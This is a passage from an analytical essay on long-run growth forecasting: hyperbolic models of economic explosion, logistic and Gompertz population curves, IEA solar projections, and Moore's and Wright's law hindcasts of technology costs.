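Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient data cannot support a law of this kind. He examined the population estimates in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who had found growth roughly proportional to population. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted a power law to the population data up to 1700, the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero, which means steady exponential growth, falls within that range, so the clear evidence of acceleration comes from the period after 1700.

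Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that steady growth before 1700 is hard to believe. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000, but the estimates show an increase of about fortyfold. Christiano also noted that this result depends heavily on the figure for the year 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, steady growth would imply a hundredfold increase beforehand, which is far more plausible. He provisionally accepted that the errors in the estimates could be large enough to undermine this evidence against steady growth.

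Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient figures would matter. He raised the oldest values by a factor of 2.7, with smaller adjustments for later ones, and then lowered them in the same way. The median explosion date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. Because this check shifts all the old figures in the same direction, it does not cover an error in the figure for year 1 alone.

In summarising Garfinkel's case, Christiano also mentions that scholars often relied on their own models of population growth to produce the ancient estimates. A growth law fitted to those estimates may partly reflect what the scholars assumed.

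In his reply to Garfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether $B$ equals 1, as in Kremer's paper. Any positive $B$ leads to a singularity, so rejecting 1 does not rule out explosive growth. Roodman also asked for an explicit model of the errors. Any curve fits if the errors can take any values, and without a stated rule for the errors, nobody can say how much better one curve fits than another. He is right about that, although his own explicit error model revealed the runs of high and low percentiles.

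### Growth in a few steps

According to Garfinkel, the main difference between the two studies is that Roodman mostly compares accelerating growth with a constant growth rate, while Garfinkel compares it with a step up in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution. Rejecting a constant rate does little to show whether there was a step.

The economist Robin Hanson had already modeled growth in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of output as a few exponential "modes", each of which starts small and eventually outgrows the one before. In his preferred version, which has three modes, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Two further parameters control how abruptly one mode gives way to the next. The model's average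 error was 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But a closer fit was to be expected, because the model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

Hanson also tried a hindcast. A version with four modes, fitted to data up to 1900, predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. The hindcast is better evidence than the closeness of the fit, though he chose the number of modes after seeing the whole record. Growth since 2000 has been slower than either version implied. World output took 19 years to double, whereas the four-mode version has a final doubling time of 15 years and the preferred version put the economy halfway to a mode with a 6.3-year doubling time by 2020.

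Even a model made of exponentials can lead to a forecast of explosive growth. Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had, which gave a doubling time of roughly two weeks. In the final version of his paper, from December 2000, the estimate was in days. The two-week figure rests on three past accelerations, one of which compares early human economies with the growth of animal brains. Roodman points out that if the pattern continued, the following mode could arrive within days and double output in seconds, so the singularity would return. That also assumes there will always be another mode. Unlike Roodman's equation, a model with steps allows the latest step to be the last.

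Researchers also disagree about whether past growth really came in steps. Garfinkel finds steps plausible because foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew by different means. Farmers, for instance, could accumulate draft animals and cleared land, which people on the move could not. Christiano answers that a step model needs extra parameters, and that having many differences makes a sudden change less likely unless something caused them all to change together. Garfinkel replies that historians do link many of these changes causally. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) offers some support for steps, describing productivity data with straight lines that become steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

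Roodman conceded a good deal when he told Garfinkel that growth may well accelerate in episodes and that he puts significant weight on the possibility that all those episodes are in the past.

### Steady growth in rich countries

Output per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. If poorer countries catch up and then grow at a similar pace, and population growth slows, world growth should settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Roodman presents this as the reasonable conventional forecast that his model is meant to challenge.

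Roodman replies that the charge of circularity applies to the standard growth model, developed by the economist Robert Solow. In that model, technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model, and steady growth follows from that assumption. In Roodman's model, both depend on output, as capital does. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, and also doubles its technology so that it gets twice as much from the same inputs, its output quadruples. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy can triple all of these in the next round, and output rises ninefold. Under a wide range of parameter values, such an economy either explodes or decays, and steady growth almost never occurs.

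This shows that economists who assume steady growth cannot cite their model as evidence for it, though they can cite the two centuries in which it happened. In a later report on explosive growth, Open Philanthropy proposed an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas. The shift to smaller families in the late nineteenth century broke that link, and capital and technology alone did not have the increasing returns needed to keep growth accelerating. On this account, Roodman's equation describes a feedback loop that is no longer complete. Roodman finds steady growth harder to explain, because population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 to 0.7 percent a year between the 1820s and the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. He therefore cannot rule out that steady growth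 is a pause lasting a century or two.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth rate falls over time rather than holding steady. The paper measures output for given inputs, not total output, so this result does not directly contradict Roodman's estimate, but it makes it harder to treat acceleration as normal for a modern economy.

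### Instability instead of infinity

Roodman takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the equation no longer applies. Inventions take time to spread, production needs energy and natural resources, and people change their behaviour when circumstances change. In one simulation, he added a slowly renewing stock of natural resources that production uses up. The economy took off about a thousand years earlier than before, exhausted the resources and collapsed. He picked the parameters for illustration, so the simulation is not a forecast of collapse, but it shows that accelerating growth need not end in infinite output.

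His main conclusion is that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. Output might spike or plunge, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion. He also argues that forecasters who expect stagnation should still give his model a little weight, because even a tiny weight makes the expected value of future output infinite. That argument is strictly circular, because the curve itself includes infinite output and so makes the expectation infinite whatever date or probability the data suggest.

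The claim of instability requires only that higher output still speeds up growth, not that $B$ is fixed or that the equation gives a date. World data since 1950 show no sign of this effect, and the case for it rests on the acceleration before 1950 and on the theory of how ideas spread.

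## Forecasts with a ceiling: national population and solar power

A forecaster who chooses a logistic curve assumes the opposite of what von Foerster did, because every logistic curve levels off. In *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (1920), Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen US censuses from 1790 to 1910. Its ceiling was about 197 million people. The country passed that figure in the 1960s and had 331 million at the 2020 census.

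Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, had published the same curve in 1838 and later named it "logistic". Pearl and Reed arrived at it independently. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints long extracts from the early papers. In one of them, Verhulst says there are infinitely many possible hypotheses about how growth slows. He chose the simplest, that the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as population rises, but had too little data to test it.

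### A population that had to level off

Pearl and Reed reasoned that a thinly settled country encourages large families and immigration, and that both weaken as people use up its capacity to support them. Before fitting a curve, they listed six conditions that any equation for population in an area of fixed limits must meet. The first was that it approach an upper limit. So the conclusion that the population would level off was circular in the strict sense, and the census data determined only when it would do so and at what size. In the extracts that Shulman reprints, they also warn that fitting a curve to data can't by itself demonstrate the law behind the data.

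The censuses did show the population's growth rate falling, from 36 percent between 1800 and 1810 to 21 percent between 1900 and 1910, so an exponential would have fitted badly. But a falling growth rate doesn't require a ceiling, as the power law with a negative exponent shows.

In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) tabulated the 1920 curve up to 2100 and compared it with three new censuses. The table below continues the comparison with counts from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which together had fewer than 2 million people even in 2000.

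| Year | 1920 curve (millions) | Census (millions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | 2 percent too high |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | Less than 1 percent too low |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | 4 percent too high |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | 2 percent too low |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | 11 percent too low |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 226.5 | 23 percent too low |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | 34 percent too low |

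This forecast was very good for forty years after the last census used in the fit. As with the doomsday curve, the error appeared in the growth rates before it appeared in the totals. The growth rate on a logistic curve can only fall, but the United States grew by about 7 percent in the 1930s, more than 14 percent in the 1940s and more than 18 percent in the 1950s. The total in 1950 was still within 2 percent of the curve.

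Pearl and colleagues had allowed for such failures. They wrote that a population stays on its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" occurs in its conditions, including economic and social ones. If conditions did change, they would fit a new logistic. In 1940 they fitted one to all sixteen censuses, and the ceiling dropped to 184 million. They declined to say whether the old or the new curve would be more accurate in 1950. The old one was, since the new curve's forecast of 143.8 million was too low.

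A forecast can reasonably assume stable conditions. But if every miss is treated as a change in conditions and fitted with a new logistic, no census can count against the logistic law. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* describes Pearl and Reed's further suggestion that a population may pass through several logistic cycles, moving to a higher ceiling before it reaches the previous one. That may well be true of some populations, but it means the current ceiling is a poor guide to the long run unless one knows that no further cycle will follow.

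Pearl also drew a logistic curve for world population. When the world had about 2.1 billion people, Time's *Flattened Population* reported that his curve would level off at 2.6 billion about 160 years later. The population had passed 2.6 billion by 1960.

### Why an early ceiling is unstable

The 1920 curve passes exactly through the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, so we can work out how much its ceiling depended on each of them. For three equally spaced values $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the logistic through them has the ceiling

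$$K = \frac{y_1^2\,(y_0 + y_2) - 2y_0y_1y_2}{y_1^2 - y_0y_2}.$$

Population counts of 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million give a ceiling of 197.27 million, the published figure. If growth were exactly exponential, $y_1^2$ would equal $y_0y_2$, the denominator would be zero and the ceiling would be infinite. Early in a logistic curve, when growth is nearly exponential, the denominator is a small difference between these two products, and a small error in any count changes that difference a lot.

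The ceiling would have been 247 million if the 1850 count had been 5 percent lower, and 170 million if it had been 5 percent higher.

Earlier forecasts would have been even less reliable. A curve fitted to the censuses of 1790, 1830 and 1870 has a ceiling of 223 million if the 1870 population is 38.6 million, the figure Pearl and his colleagues list. Texas A&M University lists a later, corrected figure of 39.8 million, which raises the ceiling to 354 million. A correction of about 3 percent to one census therefore raises the ceiling by more than half.

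Refitting the curve to a longer record also changes the ceiling. The estimate is 197 million with data ending in 1910 and 184 million with data ending in 1940. Texas A&M University fitted a closely related version of the logistic to data up to 2000 and got 443 million.

Early data reveal the growth rate but not the ceiling. According to *Sigmoids behaving badly*, new data after the inflection point pin down the ceiling but reveal little about the early growth rate. The paper also simulates an epidemic and repeatedly fits a logistic curve to the case count as the outbreak proceeds. Until the real inflection point, around time step 20, the estimated one tends to move with the date of the forecast, so a forecaster inside the simulation would keep concluding that the inflection was happening about then.

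Pearl and Reed's curve has its inflection point in 1914, four years after the last census they used. We would expect this from a logistic fitted too early, but it isn't proof by itself, because American growth really had slowed.

Forecasts of real epidemics have failed in the same way. *Sigmoids behaving badly* cites a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that forecast a peak in COVID-19 cases that October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high. New waves explain some of the gap, but Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) also concluded in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* that even models that reproduce an epidemic's past very well can't precisely forecast its turning point.

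Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to study how much of the curve a forecaster needs. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is within 20 percent of the true one with 90 percent confidence. Pearl and Reed nearly met these conditions, since their data reached 47 percent of the fitted ceiling and a census is much more accurate than 10 percent. A margin of 20 percent around their ceiling gives a range of 158 to 237 million, and the United States passed the top of that range in the 1980s.

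The rule failed here because American growth was not logistic. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, treats logistic growth as a natural law that holds unless something happens that has no precedent in the historical data. Ten years later, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low, even though he had tried to correct for the fact that fitted ceilings tend to be low. He attributes the error to bad luck and notes that it was within the expected range. That is a fair defence of one forecast, but it gives little reason to believe that logistic growth is a natural law.

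### Feller and the other S-curves

By the 1930s, researchers had fitted logistic curves to the growth of human populations, bacterial colonies, animals and plants, and many took the close fits as evidence for a general law of growth. The mathematician William Feller attacked this inference in *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (1940). He fitted other S-shaped curves, including one derived from the normal distribution, to data that supposedly confirmed the logistic law, and they fitted about as well, sometimes better. If curves based on different theories all fit the same data well, a good fit is not evidence for one theory over the others.

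He later added in his probability textbook that researchers had found logistic growth in both the height and the weight of the same organisms, although the two can't both follow the law. If weight rises roughly with the cube of height, for example, it can't be logistic when height is, because the cube of a logistic curve is not logistic. The fits were good anyway, since three adjustable parameters can match most smooth S-shaped data.

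The lopsided Gompertz curve also has three parameters. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect it to fit a wider range of data than any other three-parameter S-curve. But choosing it over the logistic can change a forecast greatly. A Gompertz curve through the same three censuses as Pearl and Reed's logistic stays within 5 percent of all thirteen counts up to 1910, and the logistic stays within about 3.3 percent. The Gompertz ceiling is nearly 11 billion people, some 55 times the logistic one.

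For the year 2000, the Gompertz curve gives a US population of 416 million and the logistic gives 185 million. The actual population was 281 million. The logistic was far better until 1950, but both were poor after that. The difference in fit is much too small to show that the logistic's ceiling is sensible and the Gompertz ceiling of 11 billion is absurd. We reject 11 billion because of other things we know about the country.

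### Competitions between growth curves

Researchers have also compared growth curves on data held back from the end of a series, which is a harder test than Feller's. In *Forecasting with growth curves*, Meade and Islam (1995) fitted seventeen models to 20 years of each of 25 series on telephone ownership from 15 countries, then scored the forecasts on the following 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and the "local" logistic, which restarts the curve from the latest observation, did significantly better than more elaborate models. These included the flexible logistic, or FLOG, whose extra parameter lets the inflection point move.

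Bewley and Griffiths (2003), in *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market*, found the most support for a member of the flexible logistic family that had lost in 1995. They objected that the telephone data showed no clear S-shape and that falling prices and new services had influenced demand. Music CDs offered a cleaner case because their price relative to other formats changed little and no other major format arrived. The study compared twelve models in twelve countries, using data from 1984 to 1990, 1993 or 1996. In the shortest sample, sales had not clearly reached the inflection point, while in the longest, the ceiling was fairly easy to estimate. Estimates of the ceiling were extremely sensitive to the choice of model, and some curves could put the CD's market share above 100 percent.

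One competition favoured simpler models, while the other favoured an extra parameter. Meade and Islam (2001) reviewed the wider literature in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* and concluded that no model is best for every process, though simpler ones tend to forecast better. They also recommended judging a model by its short-term forecasts, which should help once growth has begun to slow.

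Choosing the model that fits best does not reliably solve this problem. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested 29 models on simulated data and found it easier to identify a group of plausible models than the best one, so they combined the forecasts of several. Meade, in *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, illustrates this with cable television in the United States. Combining forecasts guards against choosing the wrong S-curve, but if every model in the group has a ceiling, the combined forecast has one too.

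### Solar power and the World Energy Outlook

Solar power is the most frequently cited case of forecasters expecting a plateau too soon. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes projections each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. These projections come from scenarios about energy policy, not from S-curves fitted to past installations, but the main scenarios repeatedly showed yearly additions of solar capacity levelling off or falling while actual additions kept rising.

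The 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. (A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their full rating only in strong sun.) The world passed 180 gigawatts in January 2015, according to a study by critics of the agency (described in pv magazine, *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*). In 2018, when the world was adding about 100 gigawatts a year, the agency's central scenario had yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The world added 553 gigawatts in 2024 (PV Tech, *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*) and more than 600 in 2025 (PV Tech, *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*).

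| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 gigawatts in total by 2024 | About 2,200 gigawatts in total by the end of 2024 |
| 2018, central scenario | Yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035 | 553 gigawatts added in 2024 |
| 2025, two scenarios | Average yearly additions of 540 or 650 gigawatts to 2035 | More than 600 gigawatts added in 2025 |

The figures for the 2025 edition come from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. In the lower scenario, which includes only policies already in place, additions stall at about their 2024 level. According to pv magazine, the main reason is that solar power is becoming harder to integrate into electricity systems.

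Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's successive projections with actual installations. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then held yearly additions roughly flat from there. If yearly additions are constant, total capacity rises in a straight line, and an S-curve does that only around its inflection point. The agency was therefore placing the inflection point in the present in edition after edition. The simulated epidemic forecasts did the same because of the fitting procedure, whereas the agency's projections did so because of the analysts' assumptions.

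The agency argues that its scenarios are not forecasts. Each one projects what would follow from a stated set of policies, and the central scenario of those years included policies that governments had adopted or announced. If governments then supported solar power more strongly, the scenario's assumption no longer held, so the projection was not strictly wrong. This answers the charge of circularity well, because the projection is openly conditional.

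Unforeseen policy is a weaker answer to the charge of inaccuracy. If it explained the errors, the scenarios with more ambitious policies should have come closer or overshot, but pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios were far too low. pv magazine also covers a peer-reviewed study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate while those for solar had not. Forecasters without the IEA's policy rules made similar mistakes. According to PV Tech, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that yearly installations would top out at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, and the research firm BloombergNEF admits that its forecasts have almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it.

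*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay aimed mainly at forecasts that AI progress will level off, uses the solar outlooks to argue that growth must flatten eventually, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. That seems right, but the essay also says solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, which is no longer true. The rise from 553 to just over 600 gigawatts is roughly 10 percent, much slower than in the years before.

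The agency's recent forecasts may therefore do better than its old scenarios. In October 2025 it forecast nearly 600 gigawatts of additions for that year, slightly lower additions from 2026 to 2028 and close to 700 gigawatts in 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It was about right for 2025, though most of the year was already over. In November 2026 it forecast 3,600 gigawatts of additions between 2026 and 2031, PV Tech reports. That averages 600 gigawatts a year, which means no growth from the 2025 level. Earlier flat projections were badly wrong, which is a reason to distrust this one but doesn't show that additions will keep rising.

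### S-curves for national solar and wind power

Other researchers do fit S-curves to solar and wind power, usually country by country. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power compared to the growth required for global climate targets* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) looked for countries where growth had already stabilised after its early acceleration. At its fastest, onshore wind in those countries typically added 0.8 percent of total electricity supply a year, and solar added 0.6 percent. Countries that started later had not reached higher maximum rates. Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C need solar to add more than 1.4 percent a year worldwide, which the study suggested would be hard to achieve.

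The study avoids much of the trouble with early ceilings because it uses countries that seem to be past the inflection point and measures how fast they grew at that point. The logistic and Gompertz curves must both match the steepest part of the record, so they give similar maximum speeds even where their ceilings differ widely.

Later growth has still been faster than these national records suggested. In 2024, the increase in solar generation equaled about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity supply, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember. That is more than twice the typical national maximum. Some countries that appeared to have passed their inflection point had not. Germany installed nearly 8 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2012 and less than 2 gigawatts a year in 2014 and 2015, when its total looked like the top of an S-curve, but it installed more than 14 gigawatts in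 2023.

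## Testing cost curves on past data from more than fifty technologies

A forecast for one country or one technology can succeed by luck. A group based mainly at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico and the University of Oxford has tested the same few curves on the costs of dozens of products, from transistors to beer. In technology forecasting, their studies come closest to the record of successes and failures that Goodman's idea of entrenchment requires.

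### Two laws of falling costs

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters have since generalised his rule, and by "Moore's law" they now often mean that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

$$p = p_0\,e^{\mu t}, \qquad \mu < 0.$$

Here $p$ is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and $t$ is time in years. The cost falls at the same rate whether factories make a thousand units a year or a million.

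Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture in 1936, linked cost to experience instead. Under Wright's law, cost is a power of cumulative production $Z$, the number of units ever made:

$$p = aZ^{\omega}, \qquad \omega < 0.$$

Each doubling of $Z$ then cuts the cost by the same percentage. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $\omega$ at −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative production makes them about 23 percent cheaper.

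The difference matters to a government that is considering a subsidy. Under Moore's law it can simply wait for prices to fall. Under Wright's law somebody has to buy the expensive early units, provided that production really causes the fall in cost. (It could partly be the other way round, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.)

Yet the two laws give nearly the same forecast whenever production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate $r$, then $Z = Z_0e^{rt}$, and putting this into Wright's law gives

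$$p = aZ_0^{\omega}\,e^{\omega r t}.$$

That is Moore's law with $\mu = \omega r$. For solar modules, $r$ was 0.318 a year, so $\omega r$ is −0.121, the same rate that Lafond and colleagues measured directly from prices.

Cumulative production grows at a nearly steady rate even when yearly production doesn't, because one bad year makes little difference to the sum of all past years. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula showing that if yearly production grows by about 10 percent a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as that of yearly production. Because cumulative production rises so steadily over time, cost data can't show whether cumulative production or the passage of time drives costs.

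### Thousands of forecasts from the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law by hindcasting on 53 technologies. For solar modules, for example, they had yearly prices from 1980 to 2013. They first pretended to be in 1985, knowing only the six prices up to then, and averaged the five yearly changes in the logarithm of the price. They extended the 1985 price at that average rate, compared the result with the actual price in each later year and recorded the errors. Then they moved the window forward one year and repeated the procedure as if it were 1986.

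Repeating this for every technology and every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Costs fluctuate much more for some technologies than others, so the study divided each forecast error by the typical yearly fluctuation in that window before pooling the errors.

The study describes its window of five changes as very short. A practical forecaster would use all the available data, but short windows leave more years for testing.

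### Why errors grow with time

Many earlier studies drew a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and read the forecast off the line. If the latest cost was above the line, the forecast assumed that it would soon drop back. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, the drift $\mu$ is its average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock. Each shock changes the starting point for all later years, because nothing pulls the cost back to an old trend line. The model's forecasts start from the latest cost and were, on average, more accurate than forecasts from a fitted line, especially over short periods.

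Suppose that the shocks in different years are independent and that each has variance $K^2$. (Variance is the average squared deviation, and its square root is the standard deviation.) A forecast $\tau$ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. First, $\tau$ new shocks will arrive, and since the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute $\tau K^2$. Second, the forecaster doesn't know the true drift. An average of $m$ past changes has variance $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by $\tau$, which multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. The total is

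$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

With $m = 5$ and $\tau = 10$, this is $10 + 100/5 = 30$ times the yearly variance, or about 5.5 yearly standard deviations. Two thirds of that variance comes from not knowing the drift. For solar modules, $K$ was about 0.15, so a forecast ten years ahead would typically be off by a factor of 2.3. Using 33 yearly changes instead of five could reduce the factor to about 1.7.

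The actual errors grew with $\tau$ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, even after a correction for estimating $K$ from so few data points. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the shocks are not independent and that a year of unusually slow progress tends to precede another. They added a parameter for this carry-over and set it to 0.63, because that value made the predicted errors match the observed ones. Estimates from the individual cost series averaged about 0.25, which gave error ranges that were too narrow.

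So the hindcasts partly determined the width of the error bars and can't independently test it. Still, a single number made the predicted errors match the actual ones at nearly all horizons from one year to twenty, which wasn't guaranteed. Longer windows of past data also gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest the study could properly test. If technologies often changed their rate of improvement, old data would mislead the forecaster and shorter windows would do better.

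There is much less evidence about the long run than the total of 6,391 forecasts suggests. The lengths of the series imply that only about half of the technologies allow even one forecast ten years ahead, and only nine allow one 20 years ahead. A 79-year record for American milk supplies a fifth of all the forecasts and nearly half of those that look 20 years ahead, though Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall picture. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at the longer horizons. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, but there was evidence of it beyond that.

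### Wright's law with advance knowledge of production

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of hindcast for both laws on 51 of these technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used the actual production of later years, which a real forecaster would not know. Despite this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two sets of forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

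We would expect this near-tie from Sahal's argument, because production of nearly everything in the sample was growing roughly exponentially. The study also left out a technology whose production did not grow. Its result therefore provides little evidence about what happens to costs when production stalls.

Other attempts to separate the laws have given conflicting results. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found Wright's law far better than a time trend. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) quotes a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion, that Moore's law "appears to be more fundamental" in 28 technical fields. Magee and colleagues used record-breaking performance from many designs and measured experience by patents. Costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, which is evidence against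 experience as the driver if patents are a good measure of it.

### A contest between six formulas

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each formula, they fitted a trend to all the data before a chosen date, forecast the later costs, and repeated this from other dates.

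| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a delay | Cumulative production one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Yearly production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Yearly and cumulative production | Worse over long periods |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Removed from the ranking because of large, inconsistent errors |

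The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but forecast badly. It includes both time and cumulative production, which usually rise together, so fitting it to past data doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall in cost. Many combinations of the two effects match the past equally well, including absurd ones whose errors cancel out until production starts growing at a different rate. Ranking formulas by in-sample fit would have hidden this problem.

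For the other five formulas, Nagy and colleagues measured each error as a difference between logarithms. The square root of that error typically grew by about 0.025 a year. Errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. The cost of beer, for example, was easier to forecast than the cost of a volatile product, and using Wright's law instead of Moore's made little difference to that.

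All six formulas make the logarithm of cost a straight-line function of time, the logarithm of production, or both, and they were compared over periods in which the logarithm of production rose with time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the choice of functional form doesn't matter much for costs.

### How the solar forecasts turned out

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast solar module prices after 2013, when modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. They expected the price to keep falling by roughly 10 percent a year, with about a 5 percent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

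Their parameters give a median forecast of about $0.30 per watt for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of modules that year at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars. That is about $0.23 in 2013 dollars, roughly a quarter below the median forecast. Prices had fallen by about 12 percent a year.

The central forecast was good, and anyone who had expected the price to level off at once would have been badly wrong. The result was a much weaker test of the error bars. With the same parameters, the 95 percent range for 2023 runs from about $0.07 to $1.26, so the price would have been within the range even if it had stayed at $0.82 for ten years. Baumgärtner and Farmer write that forecasts of this kind have done well, with results typically inside the 95 percent range. This is weak evidence of accuracy when the range is so wide, and Farmer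 helped write both the forecasts and this assessment of them.

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. Their central estimate for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they estimated 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Baumgärtner and Farmer report an average of 9.7 cents across countries in 2022, well above the central estimate for 2020. But this average weights every country equally, covers more than household systems and uses 2020 dollars, so it shows only that the forecast may have been too optimistic.

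Exponential growth was a much worse guide to how much solar power people would use. Farmer and Lafond noted that, by simple extrapolation, solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027, but they warned that production seemed more likely than cost to stray from an exponential. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, which is only part of its energy use.

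### How the technologies were chosen

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The dropped technologies included nuclear power, crude oil, gasoline, corn, refined sugar and gas pipelines. They applied this test to each complete series, including the years that the hindcasts then treated as unknown. A forecaster working partway through one of the dropped series could not have known that it would later fail the test.

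This selection clearly favours the claim that technologies get cheaper exponentially, because it removes the ones that didn't get cheaper. Its effect on the error formula is less clear. The formula doesn't contain the drift, so it can apply equally well to a product with no trend. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of coal over 150 years is consistent with a random walk with zero drift. Refined sugar was among the easiest products to forecast in the 2013 contest.

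The researchers checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies by repeatedly removing a random half of the 53. This test can't show the effect of leaving out the other 13, because none of them was in any of the halves. Running the same hindcast on all 66 would have been a more direct check.

The original 66 technologies were not a representative sample. Much of the database comes from published studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to draw such a curve for a product whose cost has fallen. The 2013 test also required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excluded any product that manufacturers soon abandoned. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is probably strongly biased.

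Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 series. Most of the chemical data come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of oil, a raw material for many of the products.

For a product that has been getting cheaper for years and whose sales are still growing, the hindcasts are good evidence that the next several years will resemble the past. But using them to forecast that a new technology will get cheaper at all assumes that it belongs with the 53 technologies rather than the 13.

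### Curves with a floor

When a technology stops improving, its cost approaches a floor, just as its performance approaches a ceiling. None of the six formulas in the 2013 comparison has a cost floor above zero, and neither does Farmer and Lafond's random walk. The random walk can produce falling, flat or rising costs, because the data determine its drift. But the drift then stays constant throughout the forecast, so a gradual slowdown can appear only through a series of unfavorable random shocks.

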